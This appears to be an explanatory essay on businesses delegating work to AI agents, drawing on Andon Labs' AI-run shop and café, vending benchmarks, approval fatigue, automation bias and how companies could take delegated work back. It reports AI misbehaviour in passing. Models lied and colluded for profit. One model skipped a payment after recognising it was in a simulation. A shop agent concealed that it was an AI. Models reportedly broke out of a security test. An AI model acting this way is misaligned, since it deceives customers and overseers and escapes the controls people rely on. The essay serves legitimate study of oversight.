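Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents broke down because their memory had filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models the two dates were barely correlated (0.17). Giving GPT-4o mini a larger memory made its results worse. Forgetting therefore can't fully explain the breakdowns. The agents often had the information they needed to recover, or could have got it by checking the stock again.

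The successor test lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five attempts. The Aggregate Digest listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $7,524 in April 2026, third among 35 models, and ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* put Claude Opus 4.7 first in mid-2026. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, so GPT-5.5's balance was roughly 12 per cent of that. The estimate does not come from a person playing the game. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap may now be smaller.

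A bank balance is also an incomplete measure of management. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation with several vending sites, notes that a final total reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some agents make their money through bad behavior. Petersson has mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more profit, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), and ZenML's summary of his company's work lists collusion and lying among the problems the company found.

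Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a simulation. A slide from a talk by Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026), shows Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs has started copying the records of its real businesses into simulations, which should make the simulations harder to recognise. Models are harder to compare in real businesses, because nobody can run the same month twice with a different model.

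### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in Cow Hollow, a prosperous part of San Francisco. The company had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and it gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and the job of running the shop at a profit, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs on Claude models, which Andon Labs replaces as new ones come out. Luna chose the stock of books, candles, games and prints, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural.

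Luna advertised for staff and held about 20 interviews with its camera off, most lasting no more than 15 minutes. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that it turned down physics and computer science students because they had no retail experience. The interviewing agent at PSG Global Solutions told every applicant at the start that it was an AI system, but Luna did not always do so. One applicant found out only after remarking that she couldn't see Luna's face.

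Everyone who works in the shop is legally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. The company says it does not want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI system's judgement alone (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the pay, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. They have also had to step in several times, etailment reports, because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the staff checked this themselves.

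Many of Luna's mistakes were ordinary. It scheduled too few people for the weekend peak, kept ordering more candles and left goods without price tags. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. According to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026), it also told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, though the shop doesn't sell tea. A false statement about tea wastes only a little of a customer's time, but one about a refund or an allergy could do much more harm.

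In the best documented failure, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took the matter no further. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its notes for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out in August. Petersson said a human manager would probably have acted much sooner. Luna had also logged "no issue" in July when another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

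Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote itself, the agent approved orders for tinned fish and greeting cards, and changes to the roster, without asking anyone. An AI system's description of its own independence is weak evidence. A visiting reporter from SFGate concluded that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions, and Backlund has said that people always supervise the high-stakes ones. These accounts are consistent if Luna acts alone on small matters and passes large ones to Andon Labs.

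Some real authority has stayed with the shop's human staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who told *IEEE Spectrum* that he was almost running the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". When Luna sent him to look for something in the back room, he sometimes ignored the request to avoid leaving the shop unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the clerk was the better-informed subordinate. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

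In April, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day. Luna had estimated that it needed $500 a day to break even. The AI model's fees also came to about $20,000, and a little over $60,000 of the budget was left.

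Those figures probably understate the loss. If the budget had to cover every expense, Luna could have spent about $60,000, which is the $40,000 missing from the budget plus the $20,000 from sales. Five months' rent and the AI fees add up to $57,500. The remaining $2,500 could not credibly have covered wages, stock and decoration, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills separately.

### The Stockholm café

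Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Baristas made the coffee, and an AI agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini, handled almost everything else. Mona set up the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

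Mona was worse at the daily ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered bread so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison (2026), it also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The staff put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona also warned a barista about an event for 150 people that nobody had planned, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

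Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona repeated orders because the earlier ones had dropped out of the limited text the model can process at once. If so, an ordinary stock record would have prevented the repeated orders.

By May the café had sold just over $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Much of the money had gone on one-off set-up costs. ZenML reports a loss of $6,000 while Mona ran on Gemini, presumably excluding those costs, and says Andon Labs then switched Mona to a GPT model.

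The business still struggled with the newer model. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that most days in November brought fewer than 10 purchases, and that on many days the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the takings. One reason was that Mona had stopped ordering fresh food in the summer, after noticing that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) reports that the only food left was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. At lunchtime, office workers and families came in, asked for something to eat and left.

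The decision accounted for waste but not for lost sales. If a bun costs the café $1 and sells for $4, ordering one more is worthwhile whenever the chance of selling it is above 25 per cent, by the same reasoning as for Larkfield's thirteenth packer. A customer who buys a bun may also buy a coffee. A café that sells out every day, or throws nothing away, is almost certainly ordering too little. The barista could see customers leaving, but this missing demand could not appear in Mona's sales records.

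### What an ordinary firm can learn from them

None of these businesses was compared with a similar one run by a human manager. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and a person given $100,000, an expensive lease and no retail experience might have done no better than Luna. The experiments are good evidence that AI agents make particular kinds of mistake, but much weaker evidence of how their results compare with a person's.

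These businesses are also tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven vending machines with total sales of a little over $14,000. At that size, the cost of the model can use up all the income, as it did at Andon Market. Larger firms can spread that cost over far more transactions, so the shop's losses are poor evidence that delegation would be unprofitable for them. Mistakes also cost less in a small business. Selling a tungsten cube below cost loses a few dollars, but a retailer with the same pricing error across its catalogue could repeat it thousands of times before anyone noticed.

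The customers were unusual too. Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. When the *Wall Street Journal* tested a machine in its newsroom, reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock. Most people who write to Larkfield about a cracked kettle only want their money back. But a large refund desk also attracts people who lie for profit, and they will have more patience than an office worker playing a joke. Hostile customers are a better test than friendly ones of how well the agent resists pressure, but a worse test of how much it would earn on a normal day.

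Andon Labs gains from attention whether its agents succeed or fail. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. In a blog post quoted by Observer, the founders wrote that they do not want a chain of shops and are measuring how much autonomy AI systems can responsibly be given. The shop could serve both purposes. In September 2026 the company offered outsiders a research preview of Pion, an agent meant to run any company by itself, so it now has a product to promote. The stories about the eggs and the rubber gloves are probably true, but a company that profits from publicity has reason to tell such stories more often than ones about orders that arrived on time. It also has reason to keep a loss-making shop open long after an ordinary owner would have closed it or taken over the ordering.

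Most firms that delegate a task already have customers, stock records and staff who know the work. Luna and Mona started without any of these and had to decide what to sell with no written policy and slow feedback. A firm that hands over its operations gradually would avoid many of their early mistakes, but it could still repeat Mona's later one. An agent responsible only for reducing waste at Larkfield might drop every product that customers often return. Its record on waste would look excellent, but the shop would lose the customers who came for those products.

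## Do people keep real oversight as more is delegated?

Andon Labs could remind Luna of its own attendance policy because a whole company was watching one small shop. A firm whose agents make thousands of decisions a day can't watch them that closely, so it has to choose which decisions its staff see. It can have a person approve every action, handle only exceptions, or audit a sample of finished cases.

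### Approvals, exceptions and audits

Larkfield's refund agent handles 200 requests a day and gets about 6 of them wrong. As before, a clerk who costs £20 an hour takes three minutes to check a request and catches 80% of errors when she reads properly. Suppose the agent also passes her 10 exceptions a day, which are harder and take six minutes each.

| Form of supervision | What it catches | Daily cost | How it fails |
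|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | About 5 of the 6 errors, before Larkfield pays | 10 hours, £200 | The clerk stops reading |
| Handle exceptions | Errors in the 10 cases passed to her, before Larkfield pays | 1 hour, £20 | The agent is wrong about a case that looks clear |
| Audit 20 random cases | About one error every two days, after Larkfield has paid | 1 hour, £20 | A rare, costly mistake falls outside the sample |

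Handling exceptions and auditing take the same amount of work here. Handling exceptions probably prevents more mistakes, since hard cases go wrong more often. But if the agent's error rate doubled among the 190 cases it classifies as clear, the clerk would still receive the same 10 exceptions and wouldn't notice the change. She would notice it in an audit, because over 30 days she would read 600 cases and find about 29 errors instead of about 14.

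Approval suits actions that can't be undone, because a person checks every action before the AI takes it. How well it works depends on whether the clerk reads the 190th draft as carefully as the first.

### The 93 per cent figure

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93 per cent of its requests for permission to act. Auto mode launched in March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and by August the company put the approval rate at 97 per cent. It blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

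A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers aren't checking. Larkfield's agent gets 3 drafts in 100 wrong, so a clerk who caught every mistake would approve 97 per cent of the drafts. That is the same rate as a clerk who rejected 3 in 100 at random and let nearly all the mistakes through. If one programming command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, accepts that many approvals are not real reviews, but blames the practice of asking users to approve every action rather than irresponsible users.

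Measuring reviewers' attention requires planting mistakes and counting how many they catch. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

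Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having equally attentive people review the commands it let through would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and programmers would probably take more care with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to justify making the check its default. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, the check missed about nine (17 per cent). In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

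### Better AI, less attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether it gets worse as the machine gets better. He hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. The applications came from an international survey that had tested the applicants' skills, so he could score every judgement. He randomly assigned recruiters to different versions of an AI adviser, or to none.

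Recruiters who had a better AI to advise them judged applications less accurately than those who had a weaker one. They spent less time on each application and followed the AI's recommendation more often. Recruiters with the weaker AI learned when to disagree with it. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

The same thing could happen at Larkfield. Suppose the agent gets 3 per cent of drafts wrong and the clerk catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 0.6 per cent of refunds go out wrong. A new agent gets only 1 per cent wrong, but the clerk relaxes and catches just 20 per cent of the errors, so 0.8 per cent go out wrong. If the clerk catches only 20 per cent, Larkfield sends out fewer wrong refunds than before only if the new agent's error rate is below 0.75 per cent. A much better agent would easily achieve that, so the finding is more a reason to be careful about moderate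 improvements than a reason to buy worse software.

Some loss of attention is also sensible. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior should scrutinise a reliable subordinate less. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse overall, so their loss of attention went beyond what was sensible. But they were judging a single skill that is hard to see in a CV, in a research task, and did not have to work with the people they chose.

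More recent experiments address parts of this result but do not repeat the original test. Anthropic's testers grew less attentive over a session, but the study did not compare better and worse agents. The recruiters at PSG Global Solutions relied on the language test when AI had conducted the interview, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters mostly lacked other evidence of this kind.

### Losing practice on the ordinary cases

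Handling only exceptions also causes a problem that takes longer to appear. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how it affected the operators of automated factories and aircraft. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator. The operator then had to watch a process in which little happened and take over when it went wrong, but people are bad at this kind of watching after about half an hour.

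Taking over requires skills that people keep only by using them. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand becomes slower and clumsier at it, yet she has to step in when conditions are most unusual. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first generation of automated plants relied on operators who had learned to do the work by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on operator training.

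In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs that doctors lost skill after four Polish centres introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

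A refund clerk also learns from ordinary cases, though her work is less physical. After reading thousands of plain claims for cracked kettles, she knows what a real crack looks like in a photograph. A clerk hired after the agent took over sees only the 10 strange claims a day and has little to compare them with. Larkfield could give her 20 ordinary claims a week to decide before she sees the agent's answer. This would take an hour a week, and the same claims could count towards the audit.

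Companies may also stop hiring the people who would have learned this way. Since early 2025, the share of junior staff among Anthropic's new technical recruits has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent. Hochstein (2026) objects in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that an industry without junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Technical hiring as a whole kept growing, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, so the number of juniors hired may have fallen less than their share.

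### Supervision at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how supervision works in a company that delegates heavily. It combines employment and usage records with surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. According to Business Today, the combined hours of the company's autonomous and interactive agents first exceeded its employees' hours in March 2026. The August ratio of six to one covers only the interactive agents, which employees direct.

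Neither comparison measures equal amounts of work. Diario TI explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of every agent and subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a task). An employee who runs ten subagents for an hour therefore adds ten agent hours, even if together they produce one short report.

The agents spend about 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for people, but this is weaker evidence of oversight than it may seem. An agent that finishes its task while its user is in a meeting is also waiting, even if nobody ever reads what it did.

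Employees could not read most of what their agents produce. Hochstein gives the researchers' estimates of how long one person, reading 250 words a minute, would need to read a week's output from their own agents: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who did nothing else for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of it.

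Overseeing code doesn't require reading all of it, because automated tests can check much of it. The researchers found no difference between human and agent code in several signs of later correction or deletion, though they acknowledge that these signs miss some aspects of quality. So far, there is little evidence that the unread code is worse. A finance team has fewer such tests, and its agents already write more than the team could read in a working week.

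Supervision took up a growing share of interactive sessions, reaching 29 per cent among infrastructure staff. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of employees in an April survey said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing Claude agents. One engineer complained that the agents present every request as equally urgent, and compared them to children, one of whom wants a drink opened while another is bleeding.

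Some employees have delegated part of the supervision too. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts other agents' requests and another that reviews their output. The sorting agent saves its user time, but it also determines which requests she sees first, and on a busy day she may not see the rest.

Anthropic makes the agents it uses, and its staff know them unusually well, so its experience may not apply to a retailer. A refund supervisor with less expertise would probably find the same volume of output harder to oversee.

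### Remedies in "Intelligent AI Delegation"

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for deciding what to delegate and how closely to watch it. They draw many of their ideas from research on human organisations. They argue for the framework but do not test it in a company, so other evidence is needed to show whether its parts would work.

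One proposal is to set stricter limits on actions that cannot be undone, which makes sense for deleting a database. But Tomašev and colleagues also count sending an external email as irreversible, and a support agent sends hundreds of those a day. If Larkfield required approval for every email, the clerk would be back to approving everything. It would do better to consider both reversibility and the amount at stake, and require approval only for emails that promise money or admit fault.

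The framework also matches the amount of checking to the task. In this framework, the number of agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate depends on the kind of work. For some high-stakes tasks, monitoring may cost so much that a human worker is cheaper.

Larkfield could test how well its clerk catches errors by planting some. Slipping two wrong refunds a week into her queue would give it about 100 tests in a year. If she caught 80, her true catch rate would be roughly 72 to 88 per cent. If the rate fell when she took on a second agent, the company would know that she had too much to check.

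DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the party that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. Anthropic's automated check follows a version of this rule. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. Similarly, a Larkfield clerk could look at the order and the photograph before reading the agent's reasons for paying.

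Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to ask for help when an instruction is permitted but ambiguous. This would replace some routine checkpoints with fewer, more useful questions. The experiment with planted commands supports asking less often, since testers paid less attention as they received more requests. But they caught only about 17 per cent of the commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of requests won't be enough alone.

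The requests also have to give people something worth judging. Claude Code's users push back far more often on plans than on single actions. Larkfield's agent could propose a rule, such as paying damage claims filed up to five days late by customers with at least five earlier orders. The clerk could spend half an hour examining that rule instead of glancing at 50 separate claims. But if she approved a bad rule, the agent would repeat the mistake in every claim the rule covered, so she would still need to audit the results.

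### Responsibility without control

Clear responsibility, another part of the framework, is harder to get right than it sounds. DeBardeleben points out that an AI agent has no job or reputation to lose. A company can retrain, restrict or switch off the agent, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences of a bad decision. He partly agrees with the objection that this is true of any machine and that holding the company liable is enough, but argues that liability comes too late unless the company turns it into limits and records before the agent acts.

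A company can also respond by naming a person as responsible. If that person cannot affect the outcome, she is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect an automated system's reputation by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over.

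One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but they were also in a situation Bainbridge had described 26 years earlier, having to take over suddenly with confusing information and little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

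By the eighth quarter, Larkfield's agents make 4,000 decisions a day. If the company made the refund supervisor responsible for all of them, she would have about seven seconds to check each one in an eight-hour day. She would be responsible for the mistakes even though she could not have prevented most of them. A court might hold Larkfield liable to the customer, as the tribunal did with Air Canada, but Larkfield could still discipline her.

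The supervisor can fairly be held responsible for the decisions she has time to examine, and for pausing the agent when an audit finds a problem, if her managers let her pause it. The managers who chose to leave 3,800 decisions a day unread are responsible for that choice.

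## Can delegated work be taken back?

Larkfield's managers can stop the refund agent in seconds by withdrawing its access to the payment system, but 200 refund requests will still arrive the next day. To take the work back, the company needs people who can do it, procedures they can follow, records they can use, a contract that lets it leave its supplier, and enough time to make the change before customers lose patience. Larkfield has all of these in the first of the eight quarters but may be short of all of them by the eighth.

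### What Larkfield would need

Handling 200 requests a day at six minutes each takes 20 hours, which is work for about three clerks. Suppose the clerks who did this work have left, and Larkfield needs six weeks to hire and train replacements. Until then, its two reviewers can spend their combined 10 hours a day on refunds, enough for 100 requests. The backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 4,200. Once the three new clerks start, they and the reviewers can handle about 325 requests a day. A customer who wrote in when the backlog peaked waits 13 days, and the backlog takes nearly five more weeks to clear.

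Because Larkfield has taken back one task, nobody reviews what the other agents decide for those 11 weeks. The reviewers may also be out of practice at ordinary claims, and a company that has hired fewer people since it adopted AI, as most of the firms in *Working with AI* had, has fewer people to reassign.

The written procedures go out of date less visibly. In the first quarter, the refund policy fits on a page and the clerks know when to make exceptions. Two years later, the agent's notes and the supervisor's answers to its questions have changed the policy in dozens of small ways. A new clerk who has only the 30-day rule would refuse claims that the agent has been paying. Larkfield could check for this by giving a clerk 50 old claims and the written rules, then comparing her decisions with the agent's. If they differ on 15, somebody has to work out which of the agent's practices were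 policy and which were mistakes.

Larkfield's orders are in its own database, but the record of what the agent has promised to whom may be in the supplier's system. An export of 70,000 chat transcripts would return the data but be of little use to a clerk with a customer on the phone, who needs a table with one line for each open claim.

The contract also affects how easily Larkfield can take work back. If Larkfield can withdraw one task at a time, it can try running that task itself before moving the others, but if the contract ends the whole service on a single day, all the work has to move that day. A discount for running ten tasks with the same supplier makes it expensive to withdraw one of them.

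Larkfield can usually repair these shortages, but the cost rises the longer it waits. Suppose the agent has become unreliable and costs £60 a day more than clerks would. After six months, taking the work back costs £3,000, which Larkfield recovers in 50 days. After two years, it costs £15,000 because Larkfield must hire staff and reconstruct procedures, and recovering that takes 250 days. A manager who expects a better model within six months should take the work back in the first case and wait in the second. She may decide to wait again every year, and each time the decision will be correct on the figures she has.

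### When the supplier sells the finished work

All this assumes that Larkfield runs the agent itself. Some suppliers now sell the completed work instead of software for doing it. The Business Times' *The problem when your software supplier starts doing your job, too*, an opinion piece by a Singaporean public servant with a long career in technology, gives several examples. Crescendo offers to manage a company's customer service with AI agents and human specialists. Superunit sells completed employment checks. Its agents find the employer, call and follow up for a reply. If the agents can't confirm the details, the customer pays nothing.

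A company that buys refunds this way has no agent instructions to inspect and no staff supervising the agent, because the supplier's fee covers both. It may still have people approve results, as the property company Roofstock does with accounting documents that agents prepare. But a junior accountant who only approves finished reconciliations has "the responsibility without the experience", according to the column.

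The supplier can also become a competitor. The column describes a call centre that pays an AI company to answer routine queries for a retailer. When the retailer's contract comes up for renewal, the AI company already handles most of the calls and can bid for all of them. If it does, the call centre would have to beat the AI company's bid to take the routine work back.

Businesses have outsourced work for decades, and many have changed suppliers or brought the work back. Buying a result can make it easier to leave a supplier when the result is simple to specify. In an employment check, for example, the employment is either confirmed or not. Superunit supplies a record of how it checked, and a customer could buy the next check elsewhere. A refund desk is harder to move because much of its policy lies in how it handles unclear cases. A company that changes suppliers also still can't do the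 work itself.

### Two interruptions in 2026

Sometimes the supplier stops the service, whatever its customers want. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Forsal.pl's *Anthropic wyłącza swoje najlepsze modele AI po wydaniu zakazu przez rząd USA* reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not immediately tell which users were foreign.

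am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) describes the effects. Open Fable 5 sessions ended in errors, and requests from other companies' software failed. Anthropic told those companies to move to other models. New sessions in its own products ran on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect. The company complied but disputed the order, saying that it rested on a narrow way around the model's safeguards that officials had described only verbally.

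Access to Fable 5 returned after almost three weeks, on different terms. According to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026), subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and Anthropic said it would automatically send some tasks, including programming, to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Forsal.pl wrote that losing a model stopped projects and caused financial losses for businesses built on Claude, but it named no company and gave no figures. The losses were probably limited, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and an older model from the same supplier could take over most of the work. A company that had spent a year adjusting its instructions and tests to one model would have found the switch harder.

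A business with a second AI supplier can still lose both at once. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had outages on the same morning. RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud service was also failing, which led to speculation about a shared cause. Cursor, a programming tool that relies on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped working almost immediately, according to Insider.gr's *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini*.

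Suppose each of two suppliers is down 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, they are down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud service that both use, they are down together for more than four hours a year. Larkfield would be safer with a backup that needs no language model, such as a claim form with menus, a fixed rule that pays the simple cases, and a queue for the rest.

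### Banks prepare to switch agents off

Some large companies have begun to plan for this. In autumn 2026, Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reported that several US banks were reviewing "kill switches" for their AI agents. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a security test and into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. No bank had suffered such an incident, but several set up teams to find out whether one could happen to them.

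A kill switch in this sense has to disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it started, because those could keep running after the agent stops. Four unnamed sources described these reviews. One said banks were also testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, since shutting down an agent can disrupt operations. Banks were also limiting how long agents may work and keeping activity records where agents can't reach them, so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did.

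The backup plans show that these banks already expect trouble if certain agents stop, and that they are paying to keep the work recoverable. But the evidence for the plans comes from a single source, who did not say whether the backup relies on people, older software or another AI system, or how long it could carry a full day's work. A bank that tests its backup with 50 loan applications on a quiet afternoon learns little about whether it could handle 5,000 on a Monday morning.

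US regulators also give banks a reason to prepare. Their guidance already covers recovery from technology failures and from interruptions at outside suppliers, according to the Romanian article *Bursa din SUA se pregătește pentru o catastrofă legată de inteligența artificială*. A retailer such as Larkfield faces no comparable supervision of its refund desk, so it will probably have a backup only if a manager asks for one.

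### A model of when to switch back

A manager who has a backup still has to decide when to use it. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) treat this as switching between two ways of working. In one, a person directs the work with help from AI and decides how much effort to spend on checking. In the other, an AI agent works alone, with only a small automatic safeguard. The person in charge can see the current quality of the work and the history of recent incidents.

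The history matters because one mistake can lead to others. One misread return label at Larkfield could lead to a wrong refund, a wrong stock count and a wrong email. Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In its simplest form, the rate at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *s*),

where μ is the ordinary rate, *s* is the time of a past incident, and φ is the extra risk that the incident leaves behind, which fades with time. Suppose Larkfield's ordinary rate is 0.2 serious incidents a day, and each incident adds 0.3 that halves every two days. Straight after three incidents in one afternoon, the rate is 1.1 a day. Four days later, if nothing else has gone wrong, it has fallen to about 0.4. The refund desk may look normal again by then, but its risk is still twice the usual level.

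In the model, human checking weakens this chain of errors. The person in charge tries to maximise the quality of the work and the progress made along the way, minus penalties for operating and checking, for unstable results, for each handover, and for being ready to switch quickly. She sets a rate of switching, ν, rather than an exact moment, and the chance that the switch happens within a time *h* is 1 − e<sup>−ν*h*</sup>. At a rate of two a day, the average wait is half a day, and the chance of switching within six hours is 39 per cent.

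No single incident count is the right point for her to step in, so Yan and colleagues trained a program by trial and error in a simulation to find a good policy. In the example they show, the policy raised the takeover rate after incidents. During quiet periods under human control, it checked less and handed the work back more readily. It scored −93.6 when the agent started in control, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in charge throughout. When a person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. The units are arbitrary, so the scores show only that switching beat both fixed arrangements in this simulation.

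Under the simulated policy, when the agent started in control, raising the fixed cost of human control from three quarters of its standard level to one and a quarter times that level cut the share of time under human control from 76 to 14 per cent. Making incidents more contagious raised that share, from 0.9 per cent at half the standard strength of contagion to 74 per cent at one and a half times the standard.

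A higher handover fee made human control rarer in runs that began with the agent and more common in runs that began with a person. Two companies with the same agent, risks and wages could therefore settle on different arrangements only because one had already delegated the work. Larkfield's £15,000 is a handover fee of this kind.

The model leaves out much of what makes reversal hard in practice. The fee stays the same however long the agent has been in charge, and the person who takes over is as capable after a long absence as after a short one. In the model, she also learns of each incident immediately, whereas Larkfield may not hear about a mistaken payment for months. Yan and colleagues point out that delays could let incidents accumulate before anyone steps in, which would make steady supervision more valuable. They also say that critical incidents may need an emergency stop, which the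 model doesn't cover because the switch happens by chance.

The paper tests one assumption against records of real agents. In 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents, and in a separate set of 9,017 benchmark decisions, knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones. This analysis, which the paper describes as exploratory, supports paying attention to clusters of errors, but it doesn't show that human checking breaks them up, which the simulation assumes.

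### From one company to the whole economy

Larkfield can always take its delegated work back, but doing so becomes steadily less attractive. Some researchers fear that the same process could go further across an economy and end in passive loss of control, in which people keep the right to decide but can no longer oversee or reverse what they have delegated. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar definition from the International AI Safety Report. In that definition, competitive pressure and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively.

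*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains it. They can also lose it at one level and keep it at another. For example, Larkfield's supervisor might no longer control how the company treats late claims, while its owners can still decide to stop selling kettles.

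Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not function without them. Firms need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. If AI can do most of the work, this dependence weakens, and with it one of the main reasons these institutions serve human interests.

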